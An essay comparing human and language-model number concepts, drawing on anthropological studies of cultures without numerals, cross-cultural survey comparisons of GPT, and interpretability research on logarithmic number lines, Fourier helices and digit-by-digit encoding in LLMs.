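A language without numerals may lack only a convenient tool for counting. The linguist Kenneth Hale (1975), in *Gaps in grammar and culture*, made this case for Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of central Australia. Warlpiri has words for "one", "two", "several" and "many", but speakers don't use them as a counting list. They can combine the words for "one" and "two" to express larger numbers, so that three is "two and one" and five is "two and two and one". In principle they could express any number this way, though 37 would take eighteen twos and a one. Hale argued that the concept behind counting is universal and that each community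 gives it a fixed form only if it has a use for one. As evidence, he observed that Warlpiri speakers who began using money mastered English counting almost at once, without formal schooling.

Hale did not test this, and someone who can build five out of twos and ones already has a method for exact number. The Pirahã, who have no word even for exactly one, found counting much harder to learn. Daniel Everett told Scientific American that Pirahã adults once asked him for counting lessons because they wanted to understand the money that traders kept offering them. After two months the adults had not learned any numbers, but children did learn them, so the adults' difficulty doesn't reflect a limit on what human beings can learn.

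A new need can also change a tool that people already have. Frank describes Geoffrey Saxe's finding that Oksapmin speakers with little experience of money made systematic mistakes in sums such as 8 + 6. They could count eight along the body, but had no way to keep track of how many of the six they had added. People who handled money more often had learned to count the six separately on the other arm. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues mention that the Awetý use a knotted string to estimate how long a planned fishing trip will last.

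Some people who can't count reliably evidently still think of a set as having an exact size, even when they can't determine it. Frank reports that older deaf signers in Nicaragua who had never mastered a counting list were unsure about larger quantities and had worked out rules of thumb for making change. In another experiment, a researcher told homesigners how many objects were in a box, then either changed the number or only rearranged the objects. The homesigners almost always repeated the researcher's gesture if the number was the same, and never did if it had changed.

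People may therefore differ in whether they can represent 37, but not in whether they have the general idea of an exact size. *Core Knowledge Language and Number* (2017) defends the stronger claim that natural number concepts are learned but universal, because children discover them as they learn a natural language. The proposal gives a central role to nouns, number words and the rules for combining them. The Pirahã are a difficult case for it because their language has no number words and does not distinguish singular from plural. Homesigners are also a difficult case because they never learned a conventional language.

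### Is exact number like snow?

Wentworth replies that concepts depend on experience. People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but they will recognise it at once as a distinct kind of thing when they first see it. If so, we should expect convergence only among minds that have encountered the same things, and the claim that people should certainly converge is too strong.

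Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a similar restriction, since it assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to what they observe. Someone who counts and someone who estimates often assign different ones. If nine nuts go into a can and eight come out, the person counting is certain that one nut is left, but the person estimating is not. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimator's concepts determine the other person's count.

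But exact number differs from snow because everyone has encountered collections of seven things. The homesigners had even lived among people who counted, but they lacked the practice of counting, which somebody had to invent.

The online essay *Where numbers come from* explains the invention through a shepherd who wants to know whether all the sheep have come home. Pairing two collections shows whether they are equal, but the shepherd can't put this morning's flock beside this evening's. Instead, the shepherd matches the sheep to marks on a bone in the morning, keeps the bone, and matches them again at night. A fixed list of words also works, with the last word reached standing for the whole set. The shepherd has to ignore everything about the sheep except how many there are, and find something durable to stand for that quantity. The science writer Emma Young points out that counters on an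 abacus would work too.

Learning the practice also takes time. Frank notes that children can take a year or more to get from knowing what "one" means to mastering the number words up to ten. They learn the first three or four words separately, then come to understand all the words in their counting list quite suddenly.

Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, built a computer model of this change. It follows Susan Carey's bootstrapping account, on which children notice that each next word in the counting list goes with one more object. In the model, storing this rule takes less memory than storing separate meanings for "one", "two" and "three", and the rule also extends to later words:

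five = add(four, one)

six = add(five, one)

The meaning of "six" now depends on its place in the list, so the child doesn't need a mental picture of six objects. The model also explains why extra practice in counting very small sets helps children who already know the first three words, because the practice makes the parallel easier to notice. But the program chose among 75 candidate systems of number concepts that the researchers had supplied, including the ones children are known to pass through. The model shows how a learner could acquire exact number from a counting list, but not how people came to invent the list.

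Exact number is therefore somewhat like snow for a child who can recite the counting list and knows what the first few words mean, but not for an adult who has no such list. Wentworth's reply should be amended to say that minds can be expected to converge when they share tools and practice as well as experience. This hypothesis is weaker, but the evidence from number supports it, since people who learn to count get the same sums whatever numerals they use. The hypothesis also implies that a concept's absence from one culture is poor evidence that the concept is arbitrary.

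### Two learners and an accountant

People are plainly more like one another than like AI in physical make-up, but not necessarily in experience. Imagine a woman who grows up in a community without numerals, and a language model trained on text full of prices, dates and calculations. If an accountant writes that 37 invoices are unpaid, is it the woman or the model who shares the accountant's concept of 37?

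The model comes closer than the woman to doing most of what accountants do with the word. It can work out that 32 invoices remain after five customers pay, or that 37 invoices of $12 each come to $444. The woman can't do this, but she can put a pebble on each invoice and find out the next day whether one is missing. A text-only model can't do anything with the pile of invoices until someone describes it.

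The woman and the accountant are more alike in how their approximate number concepts are structured. If the accountant glances at the pile without counting, her impression will be about as imprecise as the woman's. With a spread of 15%, both would guess between about 31 and 43 roughly two-thirds of the time. We have to measure how closely the model's arrangement of numbers resembles theirs.

They also share the mechanism behind these impressions. In an experiment that Frank describes, English speakers attempted the Pirahã matching tasks while repeating aloud a text they were hearing, which kept them from using number words. They could still pair visible objects with few errors, and on tasks of medium difficulty their errors followed a different pattern from the Pirahã's, but in the hardest tasks they fell back on estimation, as the Pirahã had. A comparable task that occupied spatial memory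 did not have this effect. So an accountant who briefly can't use her number words becomes quite like someone who never learned any. The woman has no mechanism for exact calculation that corresponds to the accountant's. The model must have some mechanism, but it may be a different one.

The model is also closer to the accountant on translatability, because it has an expression for nearly everything the accountant can say about 37, whereas the woman's language would need new ones. So the model shares more of the accountant's concept of exact number, and the woman shares more of the accountant's concept of approximate number. The woman could also have learned to count as a child, like anyone else. Neither the model nor the woman is closer to the accountant overall, but the argument from human variation needs one of them to be.

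Surveys of values and attitudes also suggest that a model can resemble some people more than other people do. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the answers OpenAI's GPT gave to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers grouped most closely with those from the United States and Uruguay, and were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across 49 countries, the greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70).

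Atari and colleagues also tested the East–West difference in categories. They gave GPT sets of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and asked which two go together. People in Western countries tend to choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people in many other places more often choose hair and shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

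These results are from older models, but according to IT Brief Australia, Atari's team found much the same when they repeated the survey analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) likewise reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" give answers typical of Catholic Europe. Training may make a difference, since BLOOM, which had extensive multilingual training, gave the least Western answers of the five models in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025).

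Similar answers show a match only in use, and that match is incomplete. GPT differed from every human population on some of the patterns of variation that Atari and colleagues extracted from the survey. The models in the 2026 study also gave much more uniform answers than people do.

MIT Sloan describes a study by Lu, Song and Zhang in which both GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE gave more holistic answers to questions in Chinese and more analytic ones in English. Both models' answers varied with the language of the question, though one might expect an AI trained mainly on Chinese text to form different concepts from one trained mainly on English. If the finding is right, a single network can group things in both ways, and a fixed measure of the distance between two minds would miss this. Sun and Wang (2025) dispute the finding in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, so it is weak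 evidence.

The argument from human variation therefore doesn't support a general prediction about AI. AI systems may still have different concepts from ours. A network that learned about the world without human text, for example, might resemble neither the woman nor the accountant.

### Translation that works in one direction

An English speaker can describe approximate number words fairly precisely. For example, Munduruku speakers used an expression that Pica and colleagues translated as "some, not many" for anything from five to fifteen dots. If a researcher lists how often they use it for each number, anyone who can count can predict roughly when a speaker will say it.

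The reverse translation is harder. If all eleven numbers from five to fifteen are equally likely, a listener who hears the expression still has log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of uncertainty about which one the speaker saw. A translator cannot recover "exactly nine" from the expression, even with a dictionary. To convey it, the speaker would need to add something, such as a stick with nine notches and the practice of matching things to the notches.

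People whose language has the finer vocabulary can still mistranslate, as Gordon did when he read the Pirahã word *hói* as "roughly one". Someone used to numerals may expect to find them in other languages and miss that a word means something like "few".

This asymmetry helps with ontology identification if an AI's concepts are finer than ours, because the owner of the vault wants to translate the AI's description into human terms, which is the easier direction. It helps less if the AI's concepts cut across ours, because then knowing the AI's description would not settle the owner's question.

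### Would people be the ones who can't count?

A more capable AI might develop concepts that people lack, and the gap between it and us might then resemble the gap between people who count and adults who have no numerals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this is unlikely for concepts of things we perceive. Even a very advanced system may have no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. The essay predicts much larger differences in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with better ones. It compares us to people in the year 500 listening to a modern physicist explain electronics. It also predicts that an AI will invent concepts for particular activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess. Exact number also depends on a practice, and the human evidence suggests that differences are most likely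 in concepts of this kind.

Trade shows how far people can protect themselves without the other side's concepts. The Pirahã exchange Brazil nuts for goods from river traders, and regard some traders as more honest than others because of how much they give in return. Suppose a trader owes 40 items, and the customer can compare the delivery with a pile of 40 but only by estimating. With a spread of 15%, the formula for comparing two sets gives these results:

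| Items delivered | Chance of judging the delivery smaller than 40 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 38 | 60% |

The customer will almost always notice if half the goods are missing, but will do little better than chance at detecting that the trader has kept back two. People who judge an AI's work by its visible results may similarly catch gross failures but miss small or well-hidden ones.

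The comparison is imperfect in several ways, some of which suggest that an AI's concepts would be harder for people to understand, and others that they would be easier. People with and without numerals have the same kind of brain, and children from either group can learn to count. Wentworth expects even an AI's unfamiliar concepts to be of a kind that people can use, except in systems large enough to handle abstractions that won't fit in a human brain. No amount of teaching would give people those concepts. But people today can use writing, mathematics and computers to extend what they understand. A model trained on human text has also learned a great deal about how people describe things, whereas a river trader may know little of the customer's language.

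The customer can also check the trader's claim that two piles are equal without any number words, by pairing the items and seeing whether any are left over. Similarly, people can sometimes check each step of a proof that they could not have found themselves. But they have no comparably simple way to check an AI's prediction that a complicated plan will do no harm.

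## How language models represent the size of numbers

Researchers who examine the activations of language models trained only on text often find numbers arranged by size, with less space between neighbours as the numbers grow. They find this even though such a model could perhaps learn arithmetic from digits alone, without anything like the rough impression of quantity people get from a pile of invoices.

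### Logarithmic or evenly spaced

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for a number line in six open models. They drew numbers from 1 to 20 and from clusters around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Each prompt gave a few examples of a number set equal to itself, then ended with a new number and an equals sign. The researchers recorded the activations at that last equals sign, used principal component analysis to find the direction along which they varied most, and located each number along it.

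In five of the six models, the numbers lay in almost the correct order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was only 0.41. The researchers measured spacing by comparing successive gaps between the clusters. The gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000 on an evenly spaced line, and equal to it on a logarithmic one. In the five models with well-ordered numbers, each gap was on average between 0.54 and 1.33 times the one before. All five were much closer to logarithmic than to even spacing, and three of them compressed large numbers more than a logarithm would.

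Larger numbers also take up more tokens, so a model might be sorting them by length. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, longer strings also came later along the line, with a rank correlation of 0.89, even though letter strings have no numerical size. But the line captured only 16 to 24% of the variation among the letter strings, compared with 31 to 60% for the numbers. Length probably explains part, but not all, of the number line in those two models.

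Despite its title, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, by Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), hardly conflicts with these results. The researchers gave Mistral and two sizes of Llama 2 addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and fitted linear probes to the activations. At every layer, the probes' predictions correlated closely with the true numbers. However, to keep the calculation stable, the researchers had the probes predict log₂ n instead of n. "Linearly" therefore means that a weighted sum of the activations gives the logarithm of the number, which is not evidence for even spacing. Cacioli reads the two papers as disagreeing and reconciles them by correctly noting that a smooth logarithmic curve looks nearly straight over short ranges, but the use of log₂ n already accounts for most of the apparent disagreement.

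Despite the close correlation, the probes also made large errors, and fewer than half of their readings came within 1% of the true number. The numbers ranged from 10 to almost 10 billion, so log₂ n varied by about 30 units, and a probe with a typical error of 0.1 would still account for more than 99.9% of the variation. But an error of 0.1 in the logarithm is an error of 7% in the number, which would turn 5,678 into about 6,085. Mistral answered most four-digit sums correctly, so it must have had more precise information than the probe recovered.

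### Geometry and behaviour

Cacioli tested whether a model with a human-like number line also compares quantities as people do. Cacioli gave Llama 3 and Mistral 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, in sentences such as "The number 40 is a quantity", along with 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. For each layer in the upper half of the networks, Cacioli correlated the distances between the vectors for these quantities with the logarithmic pattern that Weber's law suggests.

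The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 across all 96 combinations of model, layer and kind of quantity. In Llama's best layers for number they were 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for an evenly spaced line. The number of digits explained far less of the pattern than size did, and nouns as common as the numbers showed no such gradient. A third model, Qwen 2.5, had the same compression, with somewhat lower correlations. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a paper by other researchers, also reports this compression in the language models inside the stronger of several recent vision systems. A logarithmic scale accounted for 95% of the variation in the positions of the numbers 1 to 100 in those models, compared with 73% for an even scale. In the weaker systems, the numbers formed less orderly lines.

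Cacioli tested the models' behaviour by asking them which of two quantities was larger when the two were written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's estimated threshold was a difference of about 20%, within the usual human range, and Qwen's was 18%. Mistral's was 53%, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 4 to 36% for Llama and 4 to 153% for Qwen.

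Llama's accuracy also rose less than a human estimator's would as the ratio between the quantities grew. It was right 75.2% of the time when one quantity was 5% larger than the other, and 89.2% when one was three times the other. For a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 who judges sets of dots without counting, the formula in the section on number lines predicts about 57% and almost 100%. Llama was better than such a person at the hardest comparisons and worse at the easiest. A blurred sense of size can't explain its errors when one quantity was three times the other, which may have come from trouble with the wording or with the format of the answer.

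Both models scored between 47 and 50% on durations and distances, no better than guessing, although the vectors for these also followed a logarithmic pattern. Cacioli calls this geometry without competence. But the questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, and the models placed equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, further apart than unequal quantities in the same unit. The models may therefore have had trouble converting units rather than comparing sizes. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it. The units may also have produced some of the logarithmic pattern, since a vector for "years" could lie far from one for "seconds" whatever number comes before each word.

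Geometry and behaviour separate more clearly in the version of Llama 3 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its number line was at least as orderly as the later version's, but it scored 50% on the comparisons because it couldn't follow the request. Training to predict text was evidently enough to produce the number line.

### Why common numbers might get more room

One explanation for the compression is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited precision should devote most of it to what it encounters most often. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how this can produce a logarithmic line. Suppose a system stores each number n at a position φ(n) on a line of length 1, and can read positions only to within some fixed error. The slope φ′(n) is then the amount of room around n, and more room makes n easier to distinguish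 from its neighbours. If p(n) is the frequency of n, the best arrangement maximises

∫ p(n) log φ′(n) dn, with ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1

Because of the logarithm, each addition of room near n helps less than the last. A small addition improves the total in proportion to p(n)/φ′(n), where φ′(n) is the room already there. At the optimum, moving room from one part of the line to another can't improve the total, so p(n)/φ′(n) must be the same everywhere. A number that is twice as common therefore gets twice as much room. If frequency is proportional to 1/n, so is φ′(n), and φ(n) is proportional to log n.

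Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77, so a number ten times as large was about six times as rare. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n to favour approximately logarithmic spacing. But an exponent of 0.77 in the formula above makes φ(n) grow as n^0.23, which gives noticeably less room to small numbers than a logarithm does. The table shows how much of a line from 1 to 1,000 each range would occupy.

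| Range | Even spacing | Predicted from the measured frequencies | Logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 to 100 | 9% | 30% | 33% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90% | 51% | 33% |

When Cacioli fitted curves of the form n^β to the models' distances, β was about 0.01, which is practically logarithmic. The models therefore compress large numbers more than this version of efficient coding predicts. Cacioli suggests this is because networks lack the biological limits that restrain compression in brains, or because they have to fit numbers into a space they also use for everything else. Showing that the frequency of numbers in training text causes the compression at all would take an experiment, such as training models on text in which large numbers are unusually common and checking whether the spacing changes.

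The derivation assumes a fixed reading error, but it isn't clear that a network has one. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, examined this by measuring how much each number's vectors varied across five sentences. The spread of human estimates grows in proportion to the number, but the models' variation along the main direction of size shrank as the numbers grew, roughly as n^−0.19 in the two versions trained to follow instructions. Cacioli concludes that the models reproduce the human geometry but have the opposite pattern of noise.

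This conclusion seems too strong because it compares two different scales. Human estimates are in units of number, while Cacioli measured scatter on the models' compressed line. On a logarithmic line, constant scatter satisfies Weber's law. Converted back into units of number, the models' scatter grows roughly as n^0.81, a modest departure from the human pattern, in which it grows as n. The models' scatter also comes from differences between sentences, so it isn't noise in the usual sense. Common numbers had the most varied vectors, probably because they appear in the most varied contexts.

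### The same arrangement in different places

A model has to use the same numbers in many tasks. Hu and colleagues found the stable arrangement of 1 to 9 using sentences as different as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". But the tasks occupied largely separate subspaces, meaning that the numbers varied along different directions in each. The main directions of variation in one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another, though the overlap was 36 to 42% between naming the next number and naming the previous one. Digits and number words also lay in separate regions, with roughly parallel layouts.

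A probe that reads the size of numbers from sentences about apples may fail on sentences about multiplication, even though the two arrangements of numbers would nearly match if one were rotated. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra mathematical training, the direction that separated odd numbers from even ones was almost at a right angle to the direction of size. The same model showed the human size effect, in which small numbers are easier to tell apart, in sentences about a greater or next number but not in sentences about a smaller or previous one.

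Some neurons in animal brains respond most strongly to a preferred number and less to its neighbours. Wu and colleagues looked for similar neurons in 17 language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they picked out the neurons whose activity had the strongest straight-line relation to number, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily with number. A method that also allowed for peaks in the middle found peaked neurons in every model, though in the Qwen models few or none were among the best-tuned. The choice of method alone could therefore have determined whether the models looked like a brain. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the peaked neurons' responses to digits and to number words correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The peaked neurons respond partly to the number itself and partly to how it is written.

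The number line is also much less tidy in ordinary text. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, grouped numbers from web pages by order of magnitude, so that 10 to 99 formed one group and 100 to 999 the next. Probes could partly predict the magnitude in all three models studied. But it took four or five directions to capture 90% of the variation among the groups' average vectors, which showed no clear progression from small to large. By contrast, the depth of nested brackets in computer code produced something close to a single line in the same models. A number on a web page may be a price, a year or part of a telephone number, so its vector probably reflects much besides its size. Experiments that put every number into the same few sentences remove most of that variation.

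### How one model picks the larger number

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B completes sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model's vectors for numbers lay along a curve, but the researchers could control its choice by changing activations along a single straight direction. This happens in several steps:

1. By layer 13 of 28, the model has encoded the size of each number along one direction, at that number's place in the text.
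2. In layer 14, an attention head, which is a component that moves information between tokens, copies the size of the first number to the place of the second. The vector there now includes the sum v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers. The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly at right angles, so the two sizes remain distinguishable.
3. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a signal for which number is larger.
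4. Later layers use that signal to find the position of the larger number, and the model outputs the number there.

The researchers tested this by copying activations from one run to another. When they copied the activations representing the first number's size from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model tended to answer 3. It had identified the first number as the larger, then retrieved that number from the text. Freezing just twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 made such transfers much less effective.

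Numbers represented along a single direction aren't necessarily evenly spaced, since f₁ and f₂ can be curved. The experiments show that changing this direction is enough to change the model's answer, but the model may also compare numbers in other ways. The main tests used only two-digit numbers that differed by at least ten, so their first digits were always different.

This mechanism may explain why Cacioli's pushes along the direction of size affected Llama's answers more in an early layer than in a late one. If a model finishes comparing the numbers halfway through the network, a later push comes too late to affect the comparison. Zhu and colleagues found something similar for addition in Mistral, where replacing activations at the number tokens changed the answer mostly before layer 14. After layer 20, only replacements at the last token of the prompt had much effect. The explanation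 is tentative because the two results come from different models and tasks. The early effect in Llama was also small, a shift of 2.8 percentage points. In Mistral, Cacioli's early push had about 2.9 times the effect of a random one and the late push 2.3 times, so the contrast between layers was much weaker than in Llama.

Addition also depends on more than a representation of size. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced its activations at the digit 6 with the activations from the same position in 9999. The model answered 7,212, the sum of 5978 and 1234. A probe could read the value of the whole number so far, 99, from the replacement activations, but the model used only the single digit. Size does have some influence, since pushing the activations towards a larger result made the answer larger in 73% of trials, but the new answers were not precise. One push changed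 the answer to 2936 + 3519 from 6,455 to 12,515.

### Numbers as strings of digits

Marjieh and colleagues compared six models' similarity ratings for pairs of numbers with two measures, one based on size and one on spelling. The first, logarithmic distance, depends only on the ratio between the numbers. The second, edit distance, is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, so 100 and 200 are only one edit apart. Together the two measures explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone 21%.

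Labelling the numbers as integers, in programming notation, reduced the share that edit distance could explain to 16%, and labelling them as strings raised it to 31%. Neither label removed the mixture, which also appeared inside Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained to read only logarithmic distance from that model still gave results that correlated with edit distance at 0.39.

Marjieh and colleagues then tested whether spelling could affect a practical decision. They asked models to choose which of two test tubes, containing a compound at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a required concentration of 785. The right choice was 791, which is less than 1% away, but 685 differs from 785 by only one digit. The table shows how often three of the models chose the wrong tube.

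| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

These models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The error rates also can't simply be predicted from the similarity ratings. Edit distance explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube. The resemblance between numbers like 685 and 785 may affect GPT-4o's similarity ratings but not its answers about concentration. The question "How similar are these numbers?" is ambiguous, and people might also mention shared digits if asked, but Marjieh and colleagues didn't ask them. People can't completely ignore notation either, since irrelevant units digits affect their comparisons. But an educated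 adult with time to think would rarely choose the tube at 685.

Notation can also prevent a model from using information it encodes. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested whether models could compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Models with seven or eight billion parameters were right only 50 to 70% of the time, well below what probes of their activations would predict. Most improved when the researchers trained them on the probes' task as well as on the answers, so more accurate internal representations of size seem to have helped them answer.

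### Which grades of match the evidence supports

There is good evidence that models and people share the broad pattern of order and compression, at least when numbers appear in simple sentences. The evidence is weaker for the detailed arrangement, because these studies compared models with formulas that stand in for human data. Cacioli's Weber pattern and the logarithmic distance in Marjieh and colleagues' study are both based on the assumption that people arrange numbers logarithmically, which psychologists still dispute. A direct test would collect similarity ratings for the same numbers from people and models, and check whether the models match people more closely than the formulas do.

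The evidence that models use number concepts as people do depends on the task. Models and educated people give the same answers to most simple arithmetic questions. But Llama's errors in comparing quantities did not follow the pattern of a person who estimates, and the smaller models did not choose test tubes as a person who calculates would. It also remains unproven that models and people share a mechanism. Hindupur and colleagues' account of Qwen is detailed enough to compare with a brain, but nobody has an equally detailed account of how a person decides that 60 is more than 10. Even if people also rely on a single scale of size, an account of their mechanism would have to explain why they are slower when the numbers are close together.

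Translating between a model's number concepts and ours looks easier for approximate size than for exact value. In several different models, a simple weighted sum of activations gives a number's approximate size. Recovering the exact number takes more than this sum, because the sum places numbers on a logarithmic scale, where 5,678 and 5,679 are almost the same point.

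## Circular number features and the influence of base ten

Models evidently hold information about a number's last digit in some form other than a logarithmic scale, which can't explain how they get the last digit of a sum right. Besides a number's size, their activations contain periodic features, also called Fourier features, which repeat every T numbers like the position of a hand on a clock. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 5,677, so it encodes the last digit but not the size.

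### Adding on a clock face

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and measured how strongly its activations rose and fell with each possible period. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100, which was also strong, partly because our number system uses base ten. For numbers below 100, the activations also changed steadily with size. They combined these patterns in a formula for the vector h that represents the number a:

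h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) ] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The nine values in B(a) are the number itself and two coordinates for its position on each of four circles. C is a table of weights, fitted to the model, that turns these values into a vector with 4,096 entries. With only one circle, the formula describes a helix, because the position goes around the circle while moving steadily forward. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

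They propose that the model adds by the "Clock" method, which rotates one number's position on each circle by the other's angle. For example, to add 3 and 8 on the ten-step circle, where each step is 36°, the model rotates 3's position at 108° by 8's angle of 288°. The result is 396°, a full turn plus 36°, so the answer ends in 1. The size component puts the answer near 11, which rules out 1 and 21.

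| Circle | Angle for 3 | Angle for 8 | Sum, less full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 steps | 216° | 216° | 72° | remainder 1 when divided by 5 |
| 10 steps | 108° | 288° | 36° | last digit 1 |
| 100 steps | 10.8° | 28.8° | 39.6° | last two digits 11 |

Neel Nanda and colleagues described this method in 2023, in a one-layer network they trained only on modular addition, where numbers start again from zero after a fixed maximum, as hours do on a clock. Rotation suits that task, but it is more surprising in a model trained on ordinary text, since ordinary sums don't start again from zero.

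### Testing the helix

To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the model's activations during addition. For example, while the model worked on 20 + 31, they could replace the activations for 20 with the helix formula's version of 45 and see how much the model's score for 76 rose. At the best layer, the formula raised the score for the new answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. A smooth curve with nine terms raised it by only 3.09, and the nine directions along which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing everything the layer held about the number.

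GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. It correctly answered 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too small and 27.9% were exactly 10 too large. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too small were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which suggests that the model wasn't forgetting to carry a one, as a person might. They think the error arises later, when the model turns the helix into an answer, because its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10. When the correct answer is 76, for example, 66 and 86 also score highly.

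A model could in principle add by moving along a line that orders numbers by size, but the line would have to be very precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. Even this close a fit has a typical error of about 1.6 for numbers spread evenly over that range. When they added numbers along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Circles tolerate more error because neighbouring digits are 36° apart on the ten-step circle.

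One step in the method is still unexplained. GPT-J copies the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14, and the helix for their sum appears there in layers 14 to 18. But adding two vectors doesn't add their angles. That requires multiplication, as in the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 3 and 8 on the ten-step circle, this gives (−0.31 × 0.31) − (0.95 × −0.95), or about 0.81, the cosine of 36°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model does something like this but couldn't isolate the calculation. They point out that even one-layer networks sometimes do modular addition by a different method, nicknamed "Pizza".

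Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, supply part of the missing step for Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers can multiply pairs of values. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, in separate groups that each compute the sum for one period. Switching off these neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others there cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers that were odd when the sum was even, or the reverse. One advantage of having several circles is that the smaller ones help to rule out such near misses. The hundred-step circle could distinguish every number below 100 by itself, but its steps are only 3.6° apart.

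The helix describes GPT-J's addition better than it describes the model's number concept as a whole. In three other tasks (dividing by five and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0), the helix captured less of what the model used than did the nine directions in which its representations varied most. The helix also fits Llama less well than GPT-J, and GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100.

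### Coding numbers digit by digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) first examines the mistakes Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. The model was then tested on comparing numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. A system that compared only sizes should be much more accurate when the hundreds differ than when the units do.

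They trained probes to read each digit as a position on a circle, using 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, and tested them on 200 others. In base ten, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of the test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. The rates were 67% and 72% in base five, and at most 16% in the other bases from two to fourteen. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions recovered almost none of the numbers. Mistral receives each digit as a separate token, which might encourage it to encode numbers digit by digit, but Llama does the same even though it receives any number up to 999 as one token. The circular probes also found the precise information about Mistral's numbers that Zhu and colleagues' probes for size had missed.

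In the causal test, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by five. For example, changing the tens digit of 375 while Llama computed 375 + 0 should produce 325. Llama gave the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable shift along the line of size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but Llama probably also represents the number in another form, or had already passed it on before the change.

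Digit coding and the helix represent the last digit in the same way but the tens differently. On the helix's hundred-step circle, 39 is 3.6° from 40, whereas on a circle for the tens digit it is 36° away, as far as 30 is from 40. Both descriptions predict that errors will often be multiples of ten, so we can't tell from the errors which is right.

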